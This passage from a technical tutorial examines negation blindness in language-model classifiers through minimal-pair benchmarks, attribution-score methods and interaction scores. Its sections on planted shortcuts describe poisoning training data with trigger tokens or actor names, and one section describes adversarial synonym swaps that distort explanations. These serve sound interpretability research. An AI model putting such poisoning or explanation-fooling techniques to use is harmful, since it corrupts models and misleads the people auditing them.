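Kletz and colleagues objected that the affirmative and negative versions differed in more than the negation. The affirmative text had "tries to" and "as often as possible" where the negative one had "doesn't like to", and words like "really" had a large effect on the results. In some versions, models often failed to repeat the verb even in the affirmative text, so their failure to repeat it in the negative text was not evidence that they understood the negation.

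They therefore built a stricter test from texts like "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ____". For each model, they kept only names, professions and verbs for which the model's top prediction for the blank was the same verb, so the repetition rate in the original texts was 100%. They then made one of four changes and measured how many percentage points the rate fell.

| Change | Should repetition fall? | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
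|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "isn't happy to" in the second sentence | Yes | 3.6 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| "doesn't like to" in the first sentence | Yes | 1.2 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
| Both negations | No | 1.5 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
| "very happy to" in the second sentence | No | 25.5 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 26.0 |

BERT-large's repetition rate fell by 44.7 points with "isn't happy to", but it fell by almost as much with the control phrase "very happy to". Without that control, the first drop could be mistaken for sensitivity to negation. BERT-base responded more to "very" than to either negation.

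Only RoBERTa-large came close to passing, and a further control supports its result. If the first sentence says that one person doesn't like to smoke and the second is about somebody else, the negation should not matter. RoBERTa-large's repetition rate fell by 64.1 points when both sentences named the same person, but by only 1.9 or 10.8 points when they named different people, depending on whether the two names had the same gender. However, it still chose the forbidden verb in 17% to 35% of the main tests, and the 43.5-point fall with both negations suggests that it was partly responding to the cues themselves.

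These results are for pretrained models before fine-tuning. A classifier built on RoBERTa-large may start out handling negation better than one built on BERT-base, but it could still ignore negation in incident reports.

### Negated questions

In the EMNLP paper that defined negation blindness for questions, Kim and colleagues asked language models about short passages in four formats: yes or no, multiple choice, filling a blank and free answers. Every question had a positive and a negated form. Their score is:

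BLD = (questions where the model gives the correct positive answer to both forms) / (all questions)

The four models in the main comparison scored between 26% and 68%, where lower is better. Llama-3.1-8B had the worst result, on multiple choice, where it answered 95% of the positive questions correctly but only 31% of the negated ones. In the study's example, three of the four options correctly answer the negated question, so choosing at random would be right 75% of the time. The format mattered as much as the model. Mistral-7B scored 67% on multiple choice and 28% on free answers.

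Dividing by all questions favors models that answer fewer positive questions correctly. In the yes-or-no format, ChatGPT answered 75.8% of the positive questions correctly and Mistral 91.0%. Dividing by all questions gives ChatGPT a score of 30.9% and Mistral 31.7%, so ChatGPT seems slightly less blind. Among the questions that each model got right in positive form, ChatGPT repeated its answer in 41% of cases and Mistral in 35%, which reverses the ranking.

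Larger models generally did better (lower scores are better on this test). On multiple choice, the version of Llama with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 37 points lower than the one with 8 billion. On free answers, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to reason at length scored 17%, compared with 47% for the ordinary version. Llama's score was about 31 points higher for questions about the best-known people and things than for those about the least known. This fits the concern about Ettinger's robins, that a strong association can outweigh the negation.

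Another weakness of the yes-or-no format is that a model that tends to answer "yes" will repeat its answer when the question is negated, even if negation didn't cause the error. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, measured this tendency in 29 models. They gave each model a statement such as "Savir is probably going to be at the party", then asked either whether it is true or whether it is false that Savir might be there. They calculated each model's accuracy separately for questions where the right answer was "yes" and where it was "no", and used the lower figure as its score. Guessing gives 50% on this measure, and only nine models did better. The small model Qwen3-0.6B was right 54.8% of the time overall but scored 9.5%, because it nearly always answered "yes". Even on questions without negation, only ten models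 beat 50%, so negation doesn't cause most of this bias.

The same study compared two ways to negate a question. Accuracy averaged 52.3% with a prefix ("Is it incorrect that...?") and 33.6% with "not" ("Is it not correct that...?"). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% with the prefix and 17.5% with "not".

This result is more likely to come from a misunderstanding of the question than from a severe failure on "not". As Hasan and colleagues note, people often use "Is it not correct that...?" to invite agreement, and "yes" then means that the statement is correct. If we score Sonnet's answers that way, its accuracy is 82.5%, close to its result with the prefix. Claude Opus 4.7 scores 78.1% with the prefix, 20.8% with "not" read literally and 79.2% with "not" read as an invitation to agree. The researchers also turned off reasoning wherever they could, so the models might do better in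 normal use.

### From minimal pairs to clinical guidelines

In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, Wang and Chen (2026) tested models on medical questions instead of template sentences. These included 10,456 questions based on clinical guidelines written as ordinary prose, each with "yes", "no" or "no evidence" as the correct answer. GPT-4o-mini answered 56.3% of all questions correctly, but only 31.6% of those whose answer was "no". One guideline stated that adding dry needling to physical therapy for chronic neck pain "provides no added benefit", and the model answered that it did provide a benefit.

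Overall accuracy would again be a poor guide. Since 83% of the correct answers were "yes", a program that always answered "yes" would have been far more accurate than GPT-4o-mini.

Wang and Chen connect the errors to double negations and complex ways of saying that a treatment does not work. But they did not use minimal pairs, so the 31.6% does not measure how many errors negation caused. The model may instead have lacked the medical knowledge. Newer models also do better on questions whose answer is "no". On a separate set based on systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, GPT-4o-mini answered 40% of these questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 65%.

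### What the tests measure

Negation tests measure at least four different things, and a good result on one leaves the others open.

| What the test measures | Example | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the label or answer changes | CheckList, HateCheck | Whether the model would also react to a cue that applies to something else |
| How much the score changes | The three-score measure | Whether the change is large enough to alter the decision |
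| Whether the model can identify the scope | Yanaka and Yamamoto | Whether it uses the scope when it classifies a text |
| Whether it draws the right conclusion | Hasan and colleagues | Whether it would do so with different wording |

A test that reports only labels can exaggerate both failure and success. Röttger and colleagues counted a text as hateful if Perspective's score was above 50%. If negation lowered a text's score from 95% to 55%, the text would still be labeled hateful, but if it lowered the score from 51% to 49%, the text would pass.

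Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested whether two models could identify the scope of a negation, meaning the words it applies to. Each model saw ten solved examples and then a new sentence with the negation cue already marked, such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often". Qwen3-4B was right 76.0% of the time when it had to copy out the words in the scope, 69.8% when it had to put brackets around them, and 32.6% when it had to give only the last one. It never succeeded when it had to write a row of zeros and ones to mark which words were in the scope. The scope was the same each time, so the 0% must largely reflect difficulty with the format. Simple rules were right about 56% of the time in every format, so only the copying and bracketing results are evidence that the model did more than follow such rules.

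*Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025) avoids the problem of format by having a model choose the true negation of a sentence from similar-looking options. *When Prohibitions Become Permissions* (2026) reports that models in this test often reacted to surface cues instead of reversing the meaning.

Two tests of the same kind can give very different results. RoBERTa failed 2.6% of sentences like "The food is not poor", but 30.2% of sentences with other words between the cue and the keyword. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a HateCheck test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness.

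In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) studied this limit by training BERT on some of HateCheck's tests and evaluating it on the rest. Accuracy on a test left out of training rose if the model had trained on related tests. For example, training on negated hate improved accuracy on hate expressed through negation. When they left out every test of one type, such as negation, accuracy on that type did not improve. The trained models also became worse at classifying real tweets, which shows that a model can learn to pass a set of tests without getting better at its actual task.

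### What templates leave out

A large number of test cases can give a false impression of variety. HateCheck fills most of its templates with the names of seven groups, so the 133 texts in F15 probably come from only 19 templates. Kletz and colleagues tested three of their models on more than 360,000 combinations of name, profession and verb, but every combination used the same sentence structure. Testing so many cases gives a precise result for that structure but little evidence about others.

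Most templates also use "not" or "no" and leave out other cues that are common in medical notes, such as "denies". Yanaka and Yamamoto used real reviews instead of templates, but they too included only "not", "no" and "n't", and only sentences where the scope follows the cue. Tests for a particular field can fill some of these gaps, as the NADE benchmark does for negated drug side effects.

People can often think of cases that existing tests miss. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service, which already had its own tests of negation. The team suggested "I wish it was good", which has no negation cue but implies that something was not good. They also suggested sentences like "There was no AC", which is a complaint only if people expect air conditioning. A template that labels every negated neutral statement as neutral would mislabel that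 complaint.

Template sentences are also short. Those in HateCheck average fewer than nine words, so they cannot show whether a classifier would still detect a single "no" in a 200-token report.

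## Reading the attribution score of a negated word

Researchers use attribution scores to explain why a classifier labelled one particular report as severe, which template tests do not do. A word's score depends on how the method defines a contribution, so a high positive score for "fracture" in "no fracture" often does not mean that the classifier ignored "no".

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) lists five popular definitions of an attribution score, and they can disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a BERT model that classifies film reviews. In one sentence, the word "eastwood" got the highest score from one method, the lowest from two others and a middling score from a fourth.

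### Three small models

The differences are easy to see in three models that each have only two inputs. Let *k* be 1 if the text contains the keyword "fracture" and 0 otherwise, and define *n* the same way for the cue "no". Both are 1 in "no fracture" and 0 in the baseline, the neutral input that an attribution method compares the text with.

| Model | Formula | Output for "fracture" | Output for "no fracture" | Output for "no" alone |
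|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | *f* = *k* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Additive | *f* = *k* − *n* | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Combining | *f* = *k*(1 − *n*) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the three-score measure, the blind model has a sensitivity to negation of 0, and the other two have 1. The additive model uses the cue shortcut, since it subtracts a point for "no" even when there is nothing to negate. In the combining model, "no" has an effect only if the keyword is also present.

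### How each method calculates its scores

**Integrated gradients.** A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging gradients between the baseline and the real text:

1. Start with every input at its baseline value.
2. Move all the inputs towards their real values together, in small equal steps.
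3. At each step, calculate the gradient for each input.
4. Average each input's gradients and multiply by the total change in that input.

For an input *x*ᵢ with baseline *b*ᵢ, the formula is:

score(*i*) = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*b* + *α*(*x* − *b*))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

In the combining model, *k* and *n* both equal *α*, the fraction of the way from the baseline to the text. The gradient for the keyword is 1 − *n*, which falls steadily from 1 to 0 and averages 0.5. The gradient for the cue is −*k*, which falls from 0 to −1 and averages −0.5. The (keyword, cue) scores are therefore (0.5, −0.5). In the other two models the gradients are constant, so the scores are (1, 0) for the blind model and (1, −1) for the additive one.

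The scores always add up to the output for the text minus the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. In the combining model, the scores of 0.5 and −0.5 add up to 0, as they should. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with a sum, and completeness can be used to check its accuracy. With 20 steps, the sum gives scores of 0.475 and −0.525, which add up to −0.05 instead of 0. With 300 steps, the total is −0.003. They found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough, and they recommend adding steps if the total is off.

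In a real transformer, the software calculates a score for each number in a token's vector and adds these scores to get the token's score. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a vector of zeros as the baseline for text.

A point halfway between a vector of zeros and the vector for "fracture" does not correspond to any word. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, therefore question whether gradients at such points reflect how a model processes real text, and they use a path that stays close to actual words. The choice of path can change the scores. If the keyword moves from 0 to 1 before the cue does, the combining model's scores are (1, −1). If the cue moves first, they are (0, 0). Both pairs add up to the correct total of 0, so we cannot use completeness to choose between them.

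Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight path as the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They identify four other sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of methods. These proofs show which rules the scores obey, but they don't explain what a score of 0.5 for a negated keyword means.

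**Shapley values.** This method comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. It adds the words to an empty text one at a time, records how much each word changes the output, and averages the changes over every possible order:

score(*i*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other words, where |*S*| is the number of words in the set and *M* is the number of words in the text. Two words can be added in two orders, and each word's score averages what it adds in each order. In the combining model, "fracture" adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so it scores 0.5. "No" adds 0 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so it scores −0.5.

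Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on all three models, but they can differ on other models. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. When the inputs are 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values split it equally between the two.

A 20-word text has more than a million subsets of words, so software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of them. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known approach. In SHAP, the output for a partial text is the model's expected output given the words that remain. This expectation is often easier to estimate if one assumes that words occur independently, which is untrue of real sentences.

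*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on similar inputs. For text, the software removes or masks random words, runs the classifier on each altered version, and fits a linear formula to the outputs, with versions closer to the original text counting for more. Each word's score is its weight in the formula.

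The combining model outputs 1 for "fracture" and 0 for "no fracture", "no" and an empty text. If all four versions are weighted equally, the best linear fit gives "fracture" a score of 0.5 and "no" a score of −0.5. If the empty text has almost no weight, the scores approach 0 and −1. LIME can therefore give different scores for the same model and text, depending on a setting that a reader may never see. Lundberg and Lee proved that one choice of weights makes this fit produce Shapley values.

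The occlusion score of a word is the model's output on the full text minus its output with that word removed. In the combining model, removing "fracture" from "no fracture" leaves the output at 0, so "fracture" scores 0. Removing "no" raises the output from 0 to 1, so "no" scores −1. Occluding the negation cue amounts to a minimal-pair test, because it compares "no fracture" with "fracture". This works less well for "denies", because removing it from "the worker denies any fracture" leaves an ungrammatical sentence.

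*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) used a version of occlusion to find words that mislead a sentiment classifier. A negative score meant the classifier did better without the word. In a negative review containing "i should be enjoying this", the word "enjoying" scored −0.81. The sentence has no negation cue, but the fault resembles negation blindness because a positive word misled the classifier even though its context implied the opposite.

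Gradient times input multiplies each input by its gradient at the real text, without averaging along a path. In the combining model, the gradient at "no fracture" is 1 − 1 = 0 for *k* and −1 for *n*, so the scores are 0 for *k* and −1 for *n*. A gradient measured at a single point can miss an important input. If a model's output rises with an input and then levels off, the gradient on the level part is 0, even though the input produced the rise.

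| Method | Blind | Additive | Combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Shapley values | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| LIME, all versions weighted equally | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Occlusion | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |

### Why a positive score does not prove blindness

A positive score on a negated keyword does not prove that a model is blind to negation. In the combining model, negation cancels the keyword's effect completely, yet with integrated gradients "fracture" still scores 0.5 in "no fracture", half its score of 1 when it appears alone. This positive score reflects what "fracture" would contribute if "no" were absent or only partly present. In the additive model, "fracture" keeps its full score of 1, and the score of −1 for "no" offsets it.

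Most real classifiers are probably somewhere between blind and fully sensitive. A version of the combining model covers these cases:

*f* = *k*(1 − *λn*)

Integrated gradients gives the keyword a score of 1 − *λ*/2 and the negation cue a score of −*λ*/2, where *λ* is the sensitivity to negation from the three-score measure.

In the invented example from the start, a report had a raw score of 3.0 with a fracture and −2.0 without any mention of one. The keyword's whole effect is 5 points, so we multiply the attribution scores by 5.

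| Sensitivity (*λ*) | Raw score for "no fracture" | Attribution score of "fracture" | Attribution score of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.9 | 4.95 | −0.05 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| 1 | −2.0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

The classifier is working perfectly in the last row, but a developer who saw only the 2.5 might think it was faulty. The keyword's score would reach 0 only at *λ* = 2, where denying a fracture lowers the raw score by 5, from −2.0 to −7.0, and a real fracture raises it by the same amount.

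The keyword's score determines *λ* only if the classifier has this exact form. In an additive model, *f* = *k* − *λn*, the keyword scores 1 whatever the value of *λ*, so a full score is compatible with anything from complete blindness to complete sensitivity.

The scores also depend on the baseline. If it were the text "fracture" instead of an empty text, only the cue would change along the path, and the combining model's scores would be (0, −1). Both sets of scores are valid, but they answer different questions. With an empty baseline, they account for the difference in output between "no fracture" and an empty text. With "fracture" as the baseline, they measure the effect of adding "no", which is closer to what a test of negation needs.

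### Checking a minimal pair

Attribution scores become more useful when we compare them across a minimal pair. If a real report contains "no fracture", a developer can make the other half of the pair by changing it to "a fracture" and leaving everything else alone. The check then has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on both texts and compare the raw scores.
2. Calculate attribution scores for both texts with the same method, settings and baseline.
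3. Compare the keyword's scores in the two texts, and note the cue's score in the negated one.
4. For methods with the completeness property, confirm that the scores in each text add up to the right total.

Both sets of attribution scores must be computed for the same class. Some software computes them for whichever class the classifier predicts. If the prediction changes from "severe" to "not severe", the signs reverse, and a word that raises the severity score gets a negative attribution.

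With integrated gradients, the three models give different results:

| Model | Output, from "fracture" to "no fracture" | Keyword's score, from "fracture" to "no fracture" | Cue's score in "no fracture" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| Additive | 1 to 0 | 1 to 1 | −1 |
| Combining | 1 to 0 | 1 to 0.5 | −0.5 |

The outputs show whether the classifier is blind, and no attribution score can overrule them. The attribution scores help to explain a change in output. If "no" has a large negative score and the keyword's score does not move, the classifier may be using the cue shortcut. A third text can test this. In "There was no delay, and a fracture was found", the cue should score close to 0 for a classifier that links it to "delay", but it would still score −1 in the additive model. (Interaction scores, which measure the joint effect of two words, separate the additive and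 combining models more directly.)

*SyntaxShap* (2024), which presents a version of Shapley values that takes grammar into account, had already compared explanations across 267 pairs of sentences in which only one sentence contained a negating word such as "not" or "without". The language model Mistral 7B predicted the same next word for both sentences in 90 of the pairs, as with "A mom is a" and "A mom is not a". The paper assumed that a good method should rank the words more similarly in these pairs than in pairs with different predictions, and its own method did this better than LIME and three others.

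That assumption is a reasonable rough guide, but it can fail. In the additive model, "fracture" scores 1 in both texts although the outputs differ. Two texts can also have the same output but different word scores. The combining model outputs 0 for an empty text, where both words score 0, and for "no fracture", where "fracture" scores 0.5 and "no" scores −0.5.

### Published scores for negated words

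Researchers have published few word-level scores for negation, and most come from selected examples. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (2022) includes one example where integrated gradients gives "happy" a very high score for positive sentiment, and another where it gives "not" very little weight even though the word is important to the meaning. A low score for "not" may mean either that the classifier ignored the word or that the method missed its effect. Deleting "not" and running the classifier again would help to distinguish the two.

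*Revisiting subword tokenization* (Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2024) studied affixal negation, as in "unintended" or "effortless". It applied integrated gradients to Flan-T5-xxl, a language model with about 11 billion parameters, on selected examples. When the model had to judge whether a word was positive, negative or neutral, the affixes that made words negative had high scores. When it had to judge whether a word contained a negation, the scores had no clear pattern.

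The second result is more informative because the model was good at that task. Given two solved examples, it was right for 92.4% of all words and 85.5% of words with a negative affix. Hyphenating the affixed words, as in "un-intended", raised accuracy on them to 94.8%, which suggests that the affix itself affected the answer. A model can therefore handle negation well without a visible pattern in its word scores.

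The high scores in the sentiment task are also not clear evidence of understanding. Flan-T5 tended to label neutral words with negative affixes as negative, and Truong and colleagues suggest that this strong effect of the affixes may be the main reason for the high scores. If so, the scores partly reflect the cue shortcut.

One of the few numerical results comes from medical imaging. Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025), in *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, worked with CheXagent, a model that can match chest X-rays to written descriptions. It often retrieved images with a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) for prompts that said there was none. The researchers fine-tuned one version on matching images and prompts, and another on pairs with opposite meanings. They then measured how much the negation word in a prompt contributed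 to the similarity score between text and image:

| Version | Relative attribution of the negation word |
|---|---|
| Original CheXagent | 0.107 |
| Fine-tuned on matching pairs | 0.112 |
| Fine-tuned on opposite meanings | 0.127 |

Vu and Sheshappanavar interpret the increase as better understanding of negation. But the scores come from a single prompt. The paper gives no affirmative version for comparison, no score for "effusion" and no estimate of how much the scores vary between prompts. It describes the method only as gradient-based. A higher score for "no" could also mean that the model had learned to react to the word wherever it appears.

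Even the size of the score is hard to interpret. Suppose that a prompt has only two words, a keyword *k* and a negation cue *n*, and that the cue's share of all attribution, ignoring signs, is 0.107. If the model is *f* = *k*(1 − *λn*), the cue's share is *λ*/2 under integrated gradients, so negation removes about 21% of the keyword's effect. Under gradient times input, the share is *λ*, so negation removes 10.7%. If the model is instead additive, *f* = *k* − *λn*, the share is *λ*/(1 + *λ*) under either method, so negation removes 12%. Real prompts have more words, which makes the score even harder to interpret.

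The same study's retrieval results are better evidence. Accuracy on negated and composite prompts rose by about 10% after the first kind of fine-tuning and nearly 15% after the second, with a slight fall on positive prompts. The test set had only 70 images and covered one condition, but retrieval accuracy directly measures what the model is supposed to do.

### Testing attribution methods with planted shortcuts

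All these readings assume the scores are faithful, meaning that they match what the model computed. A score can seem plausible and still be unfaithful. People expect "fracture" to matter in an incident report, so a method that highlights it looks right whether or not the classifier used the word.

To test faithfulness, researchers need a case where they already know which words the model relies on. Bastings and colleagues created such cases by planting shortcuts:

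1. They added made-up tokens to copies of real training texts and set each copy's label according to the tokens.
2. They trained a classifier on the original texts and the altered copies together.
3. They confirmed that the classifier used the tokens. Models trained this way were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts with planted tokens, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.
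4. They checked whether each attribution method ranked the planted tokens first.

The simplest shortcut was a single token that determined the label. In another, the order of two tokens determined the label. The shortcut closest to negation was a "token in context", which determined the label only if a second special token was also in the text.

The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for BERT on the film reviews in SST-2. For shortcuts with two tokens, "the top" means the first two places.

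| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 98% | 88% | 77% |
| Integrated gradients, mask tokens as baseline | 71% | 58% | 71% |
| Integrated gradients, padding tokens as baseline | 79% | 27% | 14% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 58% | 31% |

Changing the baseline cut the success rate of integrated gradients on ordered pairs from 71% to 14%. With mask tokens as the baseline, using probabilities instead of raw scores reduced the method's success rate on single tokens from 71% to 48%. Truong and colleagues used probabilities for Flan-T5, which might have contributed to the unclear pattern in their results.

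Gradient size, the most successful method on BERT, is poorly suited to negation. Because it is never negative, it can show that "no" matters but not whether "no" raises or lowers the severity score. In the token-in-context shortcut, the second token switches on the first one's effect, whereas a negation cue switches off the keyword's effect. In the combining model, occlusion correctly gives the negated keyword a score of 0, but this result would fail a test that requires both the keyword and the negation cue to be at the top of the ranking.

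The rankings are now mainly of historical interest. Gradient size did very well on BERT but found only about half of the planted tokens in most tests on an LSTM, an older type of network, so there is little reason to assume it would be best for a current model. The testing method remains more useful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, recommends planted shortcuts because they let researchers know what the model relies on. Words that people mark as important can't show this, since the model may rely on different words.

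### Tracing a shortcut through a classifier

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more natural shortcut and traced it inside the model. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews, inserting one actor's name only into positive training reviews and another's only into negative ones. With names in 0.3% of the training reviews, inserting the "bad" actor into positive test reviews reduced accuracy from 84% to 54%, and inserting the "good" actor into negative ones reduced it from 70% to 33%.

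The researchers then replaced some of the model's internal values with those from a text with a neutral name. A few attention heads (units that copy information between tokens) in late layers mattered most. They picked up information from the actor's name and pushed the output towards a label. Switching them off reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6.

This led to a new attribution method, which multiplies each important head's attention to a token by the evidence for a label that the head would copy from that token, then adds up the results. The new method and LIME both separated the planted names from neutral names better than integrated gradients did. The new method also left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off.

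Eshuijs and colleagues point out that their method can credit a token with the effect of earlier tokens, because by a late layer its vector can contain information from them. In the rating "4/10", the method gave "10" a higher score than "4", because the meaning of the rating is clear only once the model has read both numbers. In "no fracture", it might assign the joint effect of both words to "fracture". A low score for "no" would then not mean that the model had ignored it. The experiments used only actors' names, so how the method handles negation is an open question.

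### Unstable scores and misleading tests

Attribution scores can also change for reasons unrelated to negation. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) searched for synonyms that would change a text's attribution scores as much as possible without changing the predicted class. In one film review, they replaced "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage". The classifier still predicted a positive review with 99% confidence, but the correlation between the old and new word scores was below 0.2. The attack worked to some degree on all six model types and all three explanation methods in the study, including integrated gradients.

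A follow-up by Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, found that smaller changes can have similar effects. Changing "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key" lowered the classifier's confidence in "negative" from 99% to 95%, but the correlation between the word scores before and after the change fell to about zero.

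A program searched for these worst cases, so they do not show how much scores vary in ordinary use. But they suggest adding a control to the minimal-pair check. If changing "slipped on the stairs" to "tripped on the stairs" moves the score of "fracture" as much as adding "no" does, the shift from adding "no" is weak evidence about negation.

Another common way to test faithfulness is to mask the highest-scoring words and see how much the output changes. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, found that this can mislead because heavily masked texts are unlike anything in the training data. In "The beautiful images and solemn words", masking the three most important words lowered the probability of "positive" from 99% to 72%. Masking two more raised it to 95%, though almost no text was left. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP also use incomplete texts, so they may have the same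 problem.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, identify a different bias in some newer tests, which keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. A method with an average score of 0.6 keeps about 60% of the words, and one with 0.3 keeps about 30%. The first may preserve the output better simply because more of the text remains. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. With this correction, no method was consistently best at picking out words that were enough to preserve the output.

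Minimal pairs avoid some of these problems because both texts can be natural sentences. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used 100 pairs to test attribution scores for a model's internal features rather than for words. Each pair differed by a known edit, and a good method should rank the features affected by the edit above random ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 when the edit inserted something but only 0.52 when it removed something. The test was imperfect, since the model's output moved in the expected direction in only 70% of insertions and 77% of removals. The large difference is still a reason to test a method on both kinds of edit before using its scores to judge how a classifier handles an added or deleted "no".

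## Attribution scores for pairs of words

An interaction score measures how much two words, such as "no" and "fracture", contribute together beyond what each contributes alone. Word-level scores don't show this joint effect separately. Each word-level method divides it between the two words by its own rule, so a negated keyword can score 0.5 with one method and 0 with another.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) argue in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* that negation should appear as an interaction between "not" and the word it negates, because the effect of "not" depends on that word. They conclude that a sentiment network needs fixing if it has no detectable interaction between "not" and words like "good" or "bad".

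### Comparing four texts

The simplest interaction score for a keyword and a cue needs four outputs:

interaction = *f*(1,1) − *f*(1,0) − *f*(0,1) + *f*(0,0)

The first number in each bracket is 1 if the keyword is in the text, and the second is 1 if the cue is. The score is the keyword's effect when the cue is present, *f*(1,1) − *f*(0,1), minus its effect when the cue is absent, *f*(1,0) − *f*(0,0). If the two effects are equal, the words do not interact and the score is 0.

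| Model | "no fracture" | "fracture" | "no" | Empty text | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Combining | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The additive and combining models give the same outputs for "fracture" and "no fracture", so a developer cannot distinguish them with a minimal pair. The interaction distinguishes them because its calculation also includes the text that has the cue but not the keyword. However, the interaction does not distinguish the blind model from the additive one, so a developer also needs the minimal pair.

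The same calculation works on a classifier's raw scores. In the earlier example of the cue shortcut, the classifier scored 3.0 for a fracture, −1.5 for a denied fracture and −2.0 for a report with neither word, which gave a sensitivity of 0.9. Suppose that adding "no" to the report without a fracture also lowers the score by 4.5, to −6.5. The interaction is then −1.5 − 3.0 + 6.5 − 2.0 = 0, so the sensitivity came entirely from the cue itself. If "no" instead cancels the keyword's effect and otherwise changes nothing, the classifier scores 3.0 for a fracture and −2.0 for the other three reports, and the interaction is −5.0.

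Converting raw scores to probabilities can hide this difference. The cue shortcut's four raw scores become probabilities of 0.18, 0.95, 0.00 and 0.12, which give an interaction of −0.65. The classifier only subtracts 4.5 points from the raw score for "no", but it seems to combine the two words because the probability formula shrinks the differences between extreme scores.

A second limit is that a non-zero interaction shows only that the effect of "no" depends on the keyword, not that the classifier has identified which word "no" applies to. The combining model, *f* = *k*(1 − *n*), gives the same output wherever the two words occur, so it would output 0 for "There was no delay, and a fracture was found", and the interaction would again be −1. A developer can check for this error by computing the interaction between "no" and "fracture" in that sentence, where it should be close to 0.

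### Applying integrated gradients twice

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, proposed a method called Integrated Hessians. It calculates each word's integrated-gradients score and then applies integrated gradients to that score, to find how much every word contributed to it. For two different inputs *i* and *j*, with baselines *b*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ, the result is:

Γ(*i*,*j*) = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)(*x*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ *αβ* × ∂²*f*(*b* + *αβ*(*x* − *b*))/∂*x*ᵢ∂*x*ⱼ d*α* d*β*

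The second derivative is the rate at which one input's gradient changes as the other input changes. In the combining model it is −1 everywhere. The average of *αβ* is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the cross term is −1/4 in each direction.

Each word also has a diagonal term, which pairs it with itself:

Γ(*i*,*i*) = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ d*α* d*β* + (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)² × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ *αβ* × ∂²*f*/∂*x*ᵢ² d*α* d*β*

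The derivatives are again taken at the point *b* + *αβ*(*x* − *b*). In the combining model, the second part is 0. The keyword's gradient is 1 − *αβ*, which averages 3/4, and the cue's gradient is −*αβ*, which averages −1/4.

| | With "fracture" | With "no" | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fracture" | 3/4 | −1/4 | 1/2 |
| "no" | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/2 |

Each row sums to the integrated-gradients score of its word, and all four entries sum to 0, the model's output for "no fracture". The cross terms are 0 in the blind and additive models.

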